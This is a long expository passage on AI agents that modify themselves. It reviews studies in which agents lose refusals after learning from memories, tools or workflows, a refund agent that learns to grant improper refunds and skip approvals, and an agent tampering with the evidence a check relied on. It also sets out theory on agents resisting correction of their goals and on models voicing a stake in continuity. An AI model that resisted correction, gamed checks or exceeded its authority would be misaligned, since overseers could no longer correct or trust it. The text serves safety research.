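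Developers have good reasons to be cautious about continuous learning. If one shared model learned from all its users, it might repeat one customer's secrets to another, as the model in Irregular's demonstration could have done. It would also be vulnerable to coordinated abuse, as Tay was. A developer could avoid both problems by giving each customer a separate copy, but a million copies of a model with 27 billion weights would take up 54 million gigabytes.

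A much cheaper option is to freeze the main weights and train a small set of additional weights for each customer. SEAL used this technique, known as low-rank adaptation, because it had to make so many updates. An operator could also undo a bad update by removing the additional weights. But the developer would still have a million slightly different models in use, each changing from day to day, and could run its full set of safety tests on only a few of them.

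## Does safe behaviour survive repeated self-modification?

In the main published experiments, AI systems usually became less safe as they modified themselves, even though nobody attacked them and they learned from harmless tasks. This matters because developers cannot fully retest every changed copy. Irregular demonstrated the loss of one learned refusal. Other researchers have measured losses ranging from a few percentage points on a safety test to nearly all of a model's refusals to write malicious code. They also found a few improvements.

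Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran the broadest set of tests. They looked for "misevolution", meaning self-modification that leads to harmful or unintended behaviour without an attacker, in agents' weights, memory, tools and workflows (the sequence of steps an agent follows to complete a task). Their main measures were the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a system declines) and the safe rate (the share of its answers to such requests that a judge model classifies as safe).

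### Training on self-made problems

Shao and colleagues studied changes to weights by comparing four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models before and after training with Absolute Zero. In this method, a model sets itself coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from whether its solutions work, without problems or answers supplied by people. The researchers tested the models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and gave the two coding models another 160 requests for malicious code.

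| Model | HarmBench safe rate | Refusal of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| 7B general | 64.0% → 59.5% | not reported |
| 14B general | 64.8% → 57.0% | not reported |
| 7B coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The HarmBench losses are modest, although all four models also got worse on two other sets of harmful requests. But the coding models almost stopped refusing to write malicious code. They had practised coding, so perhaps the most damage should be expected there. An operator who tested them only on general requests would have missed most of the damage.

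To track the decline, the researchers trained the two 7B models again for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten. The safe rate fell gradually, but they fitted smooth curves to the results, which can make a decline look steadier than it was.

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising tasks like those it recently failed. Before this training, it refused a user's request to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten people on social media, but afterwards it complied. Its rate of unsafe completions on a set of risky computer tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

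Part of that rise probably reflects greater competence. In one example, the untrained agent clicked on a text box on a phishing site and got stuck, so it avoided the danger by failing at the task. The trained agent clicked the dangerous button. It was much more capable; its success rate in a code editor, for instance, had risen from 13.0% to 40.5%. The lost refusal is better evidence that the agent had become more willing to do harm.

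SEAgent also got safer in one category. On tasks involving reCAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from programs, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. These figures may come from very few tasks, since they match four out of nine and one out of eight.

### Memories of harmless work

The study's largest drop in refusal rate, in percentage points, was in an agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent) is a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, had it fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds, and then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code.

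Without the memory, the agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%). With the memory, it refused 87 (54.4%). The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out, rose from 0.6% (one request) to 20.6% (33 requests). In the other 40 cases with the memory, the agent neither refused nor produced working malware. The share of ordinary bugs it fixed, in a sample of 50, also rose, from 46% to 60%, so a manager who checked only this work would have seen an improvement.

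Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same pattern with seven frozen models and different memory systems. Their agents also learned only from harmless tasks. After learning, the attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons across three benchmarks. On harmful web tasks, for example, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 39% to 53% for Qwen3-235B.

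Adding memories also makes a prompt longer, which could by itself affect a model's behaviour. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful web tasks before learning, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so the increase came from the content of the memories.

The researchers then read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to do something, such as light a fire in a house, and none of the advice was harmful in its original setting. An agent that reads several examples of completing tasks seems to become more inclined to complete the next task. Giving GPT-4o more memories at a time made it less safe.

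In a minority of cases, the memory only taught the agent to format its output correctly, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. As with SEAgent, some of the agent's original safety came from being unable to complete tasks. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this accounted for 39% of the cases in a simulated household.

Memory can also make an agent safer. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents harmful tasks and let them store their own refusals, the agents did less harm but also began to refuse harmless requests. Storing examples of carrying out harmful tasks instead reduced the agents' safety more than storing only harmless memories had.

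### An agent that learned to give refunds

An agent can also learn from its memories to please customers in ways that harm its owner, or even the customers themselves. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory showed that an action had earned high ratings, but that action was wrong for the new request. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memory. With it, the judge model in one run rated 14 of GPT-5's 40 answers unsafe, compared with 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

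In one extreme failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good ratings in its memories. In a similar case, Claude 4 Sonnet told the user to call emergency services and explained that the low ratings for such advice must have come from less serious cases. The researchers wrote these misleading memories, so the results show how models respond to them, but not how often an agent would collect them by itself.

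In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B accumulated memories over 100 rounds of dealing with customers and answered ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned from this that refunds earn high ratings.

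This closely resembles the invented refund agent, and it shows that a single incident can be enough. The timing means little, because with different customers the collapse might have come in round 5 or not at all.

### Tools and workflows

An agent that saves a faulty tool may reuse it where the fault matters more. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second, a careless tool could cause a security problem. One agent wrote a tool to check whether a web address belonged to a trusted site, but the tool checked only the end of the address, so it would accept an attacker's site whose name ended with the trusted name.

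On average, the eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The experiment shows that self-made tools are often insecure, but it does not show that making tools reduces an agent's safety, because these figures do not compare behaviour before and after. A model that wrote new code for every task might make just as many mistakes.

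In a related test, agents had to turn open-source projects into tools, but researchers had hidden malicious code in them. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. This counts as an attack rather than misevolution because the researchers planted the code, but an agent that collects its own tools is easier to attack this way.

Of the changes tested here, workflow changes are the closest to the code editing that the Darwin Gödel Machine did. AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, ran for 20 rounds to improve the coding workflow of an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but its refusal rate for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

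The winning workflow generated three answers to each request and chose one, and nothing in it looked dangerous. However, the choosing step favoured detailed answers. Given one program that only printed messages to imitate an attack and another that communicated with an attacker's server, it chose the second.

The step that chooses among answers may explain how the refusals disappeared. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the choosing step always picks a non-refusal when there is one, the agent refuses only when all three answers are refusals. If the answers are independent, this happens 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Answers to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, a sensible way to improve code could remove most of an agent's refusals without changing the model.

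### How much safety the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for several of these problems. They trained the self-trained model further on 1,000 pairs of answers, with the safer answer in each pair marked. They told the agent with memory to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently. In the workflow, they added an instruction to avoid unsafe answers to the step that chooses between answers.

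| Change | Measure | Before | After change | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, 7B general model | HarmBench safe rate | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Coding agent's memory | Refusal of malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Misleading memories, seven models | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusal of malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

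Further training recovered most of the loss, but that loss was small to begin with. The other remedies recovered about a quarter. They are still worth using because they have almost no drawbacks, and the coding agent fixed as many of the 50 ordinary bugs with the warning as without it. The workflow remedy is less convenient because someone first had to discover that the choosing step caused the problem.

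Warnings worked better against malicious code in outside projects. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse unsafe projects, its refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. They also proposed, but did not test, automatic security checks for tools that agents write themselves.

Emptying the coding agent's memory would restore the tested version completely, because the model was frozen. But the agent would also lose what it had learned about fixing bugs, so an operator might prefer to remove only the part of the memory that looks wrong.

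### Restoring an old self-description

Tallam tested one such partial repair on an agent whose self-description told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam first replaced that description with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then had conversations in which users asked for speed, and it decided what to store in its memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory.

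The agent answered five questions at different stages of this process, including what to do about a suspicious payment and whether to approve a vague contract. Another model scored its answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
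| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the change in style that remained after the repair is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68.

About two-thirds of the change therefore survived. On thoroughness the repair did even less, since (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8) = 0.94.

Restoring the description did not undo the behaviour because the model was reading two texts and Tallam had restored only one. The description again told the model to take care, but the memory still recorded that these users wanted quick answers and few caveats. The agent's answers no longer matched its description, as the score of 3.6 shows, so anyone who inspected only the description would have wrongly concluded that the old agent was back.

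This is a small experiment by one author, with one family of models, five questions and a model as the judge. It also lacks an important control, an agent that had the same conversations under the original description. One user asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, and an agent whose description had never changed might have stored that request and become just as hasty. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the temporary edit or the users caused the lasting change. In either case, an operator who wants to return to the tested version of the agent has to restore its memory as well as its description.

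### Faulty skills that lead to more faulty skills

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that once an agent has collected too many learned skills, the damage from faulty ones becomes irreversible. They measured task success, not safety, but the same mechanism could affect safety.

An agent attempted 50 difficult command-line tasks in each of five rounds. After each round, it wrote new skills and added all of them to its collection. It solved 46% of the tasks when its only skills were three written by people. Its score rose to 62% in round 3, when it had 105 skills, then fell to 50% in round 5, when it had 179.

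The agent could see its existing skills when it wrote each new one, so a mistake in one could spread to others. A faulty skill for git, a program that tracks versions of code, led to two more faulty skills in the next round. These two kept causing failures after the researchers deleted the original.

Shang and colleagues tried to repair the skill collection from round 5, when the score had dropped 12.3 points from its peak. Deleting the eight skills they held responsible recovered 1.7 points. Also deleting every skill derived from those eight raised the recovery to 6.7 points. However, this requires a record of which skills the agent could see when it wrote each new one, and existing systems do not keep such records. The researchers conclude that no later repair could recover the remaining 5.6 points.

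"Irreversible" seems too strong. The skills are text and the model was frozen, so an operator who had saved the round 3 collection could restore it. The experiment does show that searching for faulty skills is a poor substitute for keeping a copy.

The evidence for a threshold is also limited. The 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap. Shang and colleagues rely on the shape of the curve, which they say could not arise by chance with 50 tasks. But five scores with errors this large could rise and fall partly by luck. Even at its worst, the agent with learned skills did slightly better than the one without them.

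Adding a gate that tested new skills separately and together prevented the decline. The score rose every round and reached 72% with only 37 skills. On 25 tasks that the agent had not learned from, these skills raised its score from 32% to 44%.

A skill can also become harmful without changing, when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task that an agent without learned skills could solve even with noisy information. After learning skills from clean examples, the agent solved the clean version but failed the noisy one. According to *Skill-V* (2026), existing agents rarely check whether their stored skills are still valid.

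### Groups that learn only from themselves

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a group of AI agents cannot stay safe if it keeps training on its own output without outside information. Let π\* be the distribution of answers that would meet human standards of safety, and Θ_t the state of the group after t rounds. If each state depends only on the previous one, then

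I(π\*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π\*; Θ_t),

where I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The group cannot regain information about human standards once it has lost it, much as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot recover detail missing from the first copy.

The inequality allows the information to stay the same, so Wang and colleagues need another reason to expect a loss. They point out that rare behaviour may be missing from the training data. If an answer of type A has probability P(A) and the group trains on N answers, the chance that none of them is of type A is

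(1 − P(A))^N.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a refusal of a rare but dangerous request, and the group trains on 10,000 of its own answers. The chance that the training data contains no such refusal is about 37%. The researchers assume that behaviour missing from the data tends to fade, so the refusal would be even less likely to appear in the next round.

Safety could plausibly decline this way, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about fading. The full title says that safety is "always vanishing", whereas the formal result is only that isolated groups typically degrade. A group could also keep a frozen copy of one original model to supply examples of rare refusals. The group would still be isolated by the paper's definition, and it would lose none of the original information.

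The examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are weak evidence. Agents there invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and some agreed enthusiastically with a call to break free of human control. But people could have prompted such posts, and agents can play along with a story without having changed. Wang and colleagues also report a loss of safety in two small closed systems based on Qwen3-8B, one of which retrained its models while the other accumulated memories.

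Absolute Zero also provides useful evidence, because its models gradually became less safe as they learned from problems they had set themselves. Their only outside feedback came from a computer that checked their code, which told them nothing about human values. Most of the safety that one model had lost was restored by 1,000 pairs of answers from outside the system, as the theory would predict.

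### Self-direction or any further training?

Shao and colleagues also compared Absolute Zero with ordinary fine-tuning. They collected the problems that the 7B coding model had set itself and solved correctly, then fine-tuned the original model on these solutions. The safe rate on HarmBench was 70.5% for the original model, 63.5% after Absolute Zero and 52.25% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore did more than twice as much damage. The researchers found nothing harmful in the training data, and earlier studies they cite had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. The most likely cause is further training that rewards success at tasks and does not take refusals into account, whoever directs it. But this is only one comparison, and the model wrote the data in both cases, so problems written by people might have done less damage.

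The memory experiments suggest much the same. In the 40 cases with misleading memories, the models followed the memories even though researchers had written them. There is no sign that an agent's own notes do more harm than a person's notes with the same content.

These results support the fourth premise of the argument for loss of control, that some unreviewed changes affect safety, but they don't show that self-directed changes are especially dangerous. Self-direction makes changes more frequent. A developer might fine-tune a model a few times a year and retest it each time, whereas an agent with a memory can change after serving each customer.

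### Speed of the loss, and newer models

Whether safety declines gradually or suddenly seems to depend on which part of the system changes. Self-training made many small adjustments to the weights, and the safe rate fell gradually over 200 steps. The customer-service agent's safety collapsed within ten rounds because one memory could influence its answers to many later customers. Zhao and colleagues tested their agents every 20 steps and found that harmful behaviour rose sharply early on and then levelled off, although safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. An agent with a memory may therefore need testing after almost every update, while a model that trains slowly could reasonably be tested less often.

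The exact numbers probably do not apply to current models. The safety studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and some were not very safe to begin with. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, refused barely a third of the requests for malicious code before its workflow changed. In the cases with misleading memories, GPT-5 did much better than the other models, so newer models may be less prone to this problem.

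There are still reasons to expect safety to decline in newer models. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused almost everything at first, but its refusal rate then fell by 45 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the fewest harmful web tasks both before and after learning, but its attack success rate still rose by about 35%, the same proportion as GPT-4o's. However, researchers who look for a decline and find none have less reason to publish, so the literature may overstate how widespread the problem is.

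Stronger models should be better at recognising a misleading memory. But they will also make fewer of the formatting and navigation mistakes that kept earlier agents from doing harm, so their safety will depend more on their willingness to refuse.

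## Would a capable system keep its own goals fixed?

The agents in the last section lost some of their caution through edits that looked useful at the time. According to an older argument, more capable systems would avoid this. An agent that could foresee how an edit would change its goals would reject a bad edit, because the result would be worse by its current goals. If this is right, the drift that researchers have measured may fade as agents improve, though the argument may apply only to a kind of system that nobody has built.

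### The argument for stability

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect these functions from modification. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goal better. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, so the argument does not depend on machines having urges or feelings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later included goal preservation in a broader thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

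Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the top score.

Some invented numbers show how the agent would decide. Suppose it gets one point for a win and nothing otherwise, and counts each game at 90% of the value of the game before. Winning every game forever would then be worth

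1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points.

If the agent wins 60% of its games, it can expect 6 points. Using the command would leave it no reason to play well, so suppose it would then win only 5% of its games. That future is worth 0.5 points under its present utility function. The new function would give it a perfect score, but the agent decides using its present one, so it leaves the bug alone.

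An agent that reasons this way could still change its goal. If an opponent offered to forfeit the next ten games in return for the change, the deal would be worth about 6.7 points by the agent's present utility function, and the agent would accept. Omohundro also allows that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions.

### Which agents preserve their goals

Everitt and colleagues proved that goal preservation depends on how an agent calculates value. In their model, every action has two parts. One is something the agent does in the world, and the other is its choice of the policy (the rule for picking actions) or utility function that it will have at the next step. They compare three ways of valuing such an action:

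- Hedonistic: the expected value of u_{t+1} + γV(π)
- Ignorant: the expected value of u_t + γV_t(π)
- Realistic: the expected value of u_t + γV_t(π_{t+1})

Here u_t and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, and u_{t+1} and π_{t+1} are the ones it will have after the action. V is the value of everything that follows, and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the chess example. A hedonistic agent evaluates each outcome with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep choosing moves as it does now even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the modified agent will choose the moves.

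With the numbers above, the three agents value the bug like this:

| Agent | Leaves the bug alone | Uses the bug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |

For the hedonistic agent, giving itself a perfect score is always an optimal choice. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case its only remaining goal would be to survive and keep that score, and people might struggle to stop it. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself, but it could damage itself by accident because it rates harmless and ruinous edits the same.

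The realistic agent will make only changes that leave it acting equally well by its original utility function. It might still rewrite its code to run faster. Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties. This matters because Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which can rate a disastrous edit as highly as no edit.

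The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent starts with an explicit utility function and a policy that is already optimal for it. It knows what each change to itself will do, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax. Its beliefs about the world do not depend on its past changes to its own code. But the agent can make any change to itself at any time, so the result also covers agents with fewer options.

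Under the theorem, a realistic agent will not change its utility function, but it could still cheat by tampering with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, a coding agent did something similar when it interfered with the evidence used to check for false claims but left the check itself unchanged.

### Rewriting only after a proof

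Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would preserve its goal by requiring a proof before every change. Its original software contains axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe its hardware, its own code, its information about its environment, and its utility function. Schmidhuber's survey of AI's first 75 years, *2006* (2007), describes a proof searcher in the software that works through pairs of programs and possible proofs. When the searcher finds a valid proof that running the paired program would rewrite the software in a way that increases utility, the machine makes the rewrite.

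A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher. *Gödel Machines* claims that every such rewrite is the best available, because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by continuing to search for another. The machine could replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement was useful as measured by the present one. In the chess example, that would require a proof that 0.5 is more than 6, so the machine would keep its present function.

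This safeguard is very strong, but it covers only changes whose benefits the machine can prove, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead. Even an agent with unlimited time to look for proofs would have trouble with one important kind of change.

### Why an agent cannot simply prove that its successor is safe

In 2013 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what they called the tiling agents problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the problem of how an agent can make sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals. Agents that reason by formal proof run into what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

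The theorem concerns any formal system Σ at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic. In the notation of *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), it states that

if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X,

where ⊢ means "proves", X is any statement, and Prov(X) means that Σ can prove X. In plain words, if a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can already prove X itself. This is surprising, because most people would accept the first claim about any statement at all. The point of a proof is that it guarantees the truth of what it proves. But a consistent system cannot prove this about itself in general, or it would be able to prove everything.

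The reason involves a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If the system can prove L, then X is true." Suppose the system can prove that a proof of X would make X true. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Imagine that the system can prove L. It can then also prove that it can prove L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting L together with this fact, it can prove X.
2. By the starting assumption, X is then true. So if the system can prove L, X is true.
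3. But that is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
4. By the reasoning in step 1, the system can therefore prove X.

Suppose an agent, A, acts only after proving in a system T that the action is safe. Before A builds a faster successor, B, that will follow the same rule and also use T, it has to prove that whatever B does will be safe. A can easily prove that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, A also needs to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". But A reasons in T too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove this only about actions that T can already prove safe.

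A could still check each of B's actions by finding the proof itself, but it cannot approve them all in advance. An agent builds a more capable successor because it cannot work out everything the successor will do. If A could prove the general claim, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

There may be nothing wrong with B. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent about to rewrite itself cannot even affirm that its own reasoning so far was sound. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty if its new code will keep searching for proofs and acting on them.

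### What later work resolved

An agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation would then have a weaker proof system than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Lenat adopted a similar rule for Eurisko after H59, though for more practical reasons.

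*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they describe agents that reason about themselves. It proposes two alternative logics that avoid the inconsistency.

The obstacle also matters less for an agent that does not insist on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he had not shown that such agents would preserve their goals. The paper sketches basic results on goal preservation for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent could build a successor that it considered very likely to share its goals, much as a company hires an accountant without mathematical proof that the accountant is honest.

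Löb's theorem is therefore poor evidence that goals will drift. It rules out one way of guaranteeing that they won't, but an agent may still keep its goals without a guarantee.

Probabilistic trust requires good predictions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned research notes, drops the assumption that an agent knows exactly what it will choose later. If the agent's prediction error is at most ε, a self-modification can look better than making no change by as much as ε, but no more.

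The chess agent would choose the bug only if its estimates were off by at least 5.5 points, so it should be safe from that. But an edit that lowers its chance of winning from 60% to 59% is only 0.1 points worse. If its estimates can be off by 0.2 points, it could accept such an edit, and thirty of them would halve its chance of winning. Mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but an agent that picks the best-looking of many possible edits will tend to pick ones it has overestimated.

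### Agents without a single goal

Today's language-model agents have no obvious equivalent of the chess agent's utility function. The refund agent's aims are spread across its weights, instructions and memory, which can conflict. When it wrote its rule about avoiding unnecessary steps, it did not need to calculate how much the rule would set back its old goals, and it is unclear which part of the agent would have defined those goals. Developers often train models with rewards, but a trained model does not necessarily calculate its expected reward when it acts.

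If one of the three types describes such agents, it is probably the ignorant one. To repair an application, Irregular's coding agent replaced the model it was running on. A narrow view of what the repair would affect was enough to cause this, without a new goal. Some agents are also bad at predicting the effects of their edits. The 9-billion-weight model that edited itself submitted changes that reduced its accuracy to zero.

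Greater capability should improve these predictions. Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals, which would make them more like the agents in the theorem. But greater capability could also make a system's goals less stable. The pseudonymous writer TsviBT (2024) argues in a post, *TsviBT's Shortform*, that a highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, that such a source involves deep change, and that this change puts strong pressure on everything else in the mind.

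Suppose the refund agent aims to treat customers fairly. It learns to predict which customers will complain, and begins to count a refund as fair if it prevents a complaint. The word "fairly" is still in its instructions, but the agent now applies it differently. To resist this kind of change, an agent would have to know what its goal originally meant in cases it had never seen. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent may not fully understand itself or its own goals.

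The measured drift is evidence against assuming that current agents protect their goals. It is much weaker evidence about a future agent with an explicit goal and good foresight, because none of the agents in those experiments had both. Similarly, a theorem about perfect agents gives little reason to expect stable goals in an assistant that edits a text file after each conversation.

### Selection among variants

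Even if every agent kept its goals fixed, the mix of goals among agents in use could change, because some agents get copied more than others. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that natural selection would act on AI agents, as it does wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates. He expected it to favour selfish agents.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of its refund agent, and 100 of them have learned to skip approvals. Every week it replaces some copies with duplicates of those that close the most cases, and so the number of hasty agents grows 10% faster than the number of careful ones. After t weeks, the ratio of hasty to careful agents is

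(1/99) × 1.1^t.

The hasty agents are a majority after 49 weeks and more than 99% of the total after 100 weeks. No agent has changed its goal in that time. The company could reverse the trend by copying the agents with the fewest improper payments, if it could detect those payments.

A more ambitious version of the argument concerns a fully autonomous AI that maintains its own hardware. It must keep replacing parts as they wear out, and any code or component that helps bring about its own replacement becomes more common. On this view, even a single system is a population of parts, and over time it would drift towards whatever sustains its machinery, regardless of its original goal. The conditions that suit machines could be deadly to people.

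The usual reply is that computers copy software almost perfectly, so a system could keep spare copies of its goals and correct any errors. Comparing copies would certainly reveal a flipped bit, but not a harmful effect that appears only when certain parts meet certain conditions, since every copy might have the same flaw. Still, the argument does not establish how strong the selection would be relative to the system's deliberate efforts to resist it. Supporters have suggested that human extinction would follow within a few hundred years at most, but they have not worked out the rates, and some critics doubt the effect would be measurable before the sun dies.

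The example of the refund agents is more plausible because it requires neither copying errors nor self-maintaining hardware. The agents' own edits supply the variation, the company selects among the agents, and exact copies of a hasty agent are equally hasty.

### Which self would an agent preserve?

In the model by Everitt and colleagues, an agent has one policy and one utility function, so it is clear what it would protect. In *Compound Agents Agenda*, a November 2026 post, Gorbachev argues that this is far from clear for agents based on language models. Gorbachev accepts that agents with different goals would tend towards self-preservation and self-improvement, but asks what the "self" would be. Most of an agent's abilities lie in its weights, but it doesn't follow that the agent would treat the weights as itself.

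What an agent identified with would affect which changes it resisted. A refund agent that identified with its weights might oppose retraining but let anyone rewrite its memory. One that identified with its memory might welcome a new model, even one with quite different habits, but resist having its memory restored to an earlier version. Either agent would fail to protect something that shapes its behaviour.

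In *One unbroken Claude, or a thousand glued together?*, datawitch (2026) gives informal evidence that Anthropic's Claude models tend to bring up continuity when people ask what they want. When questioned further, the models usually answer that the self is the weights plus the context window, the text the model is currently working with. An agent that acted on this answer might object to the end of a long conversation as well as to an upgrade. But a model's answer may only repeat ideas from its training data, and it is a poor guide to what an agent would do if it could prevent a change. Experiments could test what agents would do by giving them a choice between protecting their memory and protecting their weights.

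An agent may start several subagents, or temporary copies, to work on parts of a task. datawitch points out that discarding them seems to conflict with a desire for continuity, while keeping them all would use more and more computing power. An agent might also consider itself preserved as long as one copy survived, and would then have little reason to protect any particular copy from a harmful edit.

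### Stable goals can be the wrong goals

A system that reliably keeps its goal is safe only if that goal is good. Suppose the refund agent were a realistic agent, and its developers had given it one point for every refund it paid within an hour. It earns 1,000 points a week. The developers then notice the unapproved payments and want to give it a corrected utility function, under which it would wait for approval and pay only 700 refunds a week within an hour. By its present function, the agent would lose 300 points a week if it were corrected, so it has a reason to prevent the correction if doing so would lose it fewer points. The chess agent left the bug alone for the same reason.

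Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and identify resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents. Letting people correct the goal gradually may not solve it. If an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, meaning it no longer tries actions that look worse but could reveal a mistake in its beliefs. The theorem does not rule out these changes, because it assumes that the agent's policy was already optimal for its original utility function.

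An agent whose goals drift is less predictable, but it may be easier to correct because it has no settled goal to defend. Its owner can replace a bad rule in its memory without the agent resisting. However, the owner has to keep checking the agent, since the correction may not last either.

Even with a fixed goal, a released system may not behave as stably as people expect. An agent whose goal is to win at chess may study openings in its first month and learn to tamper with the chessboard program in its second. Its goal has not changed, but a test run in the first month would not have detected the tampering.

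A single system could also drift first and then become stable. An agent with no clear goal and little foresight might drift for a year, then become capable enough to protect its goals. It would then protect the goals it had drifted into, which might no longer include asking for approval. People would therefore have their best chance to correct it before it became good at protecting its goals.

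## How can fast self-modification be monitored and limited?

Nobody can yet rely on an agent to protect its own good behaviour, so its operator has to control changes to it from outside. Companies already do this with changes made by human programmers, and call it change management. The main measures, in order, are write permission, a record of the change, a gate it must pass before release, a limited release, monitoring and rollback. Few companies would want all six for every edit, because an edit that takes an agent seconds could then take a week.

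### Write permission

An operator can lock any layer by denying the agent permission to write to the relevant files. This removes the need to review the agent's changes to those files, and it works however fast the agent is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that production systems rule out self-modification of weights altogether. An operator could enforce this with the read-only weights discussed in connection with Irregular's experiments.

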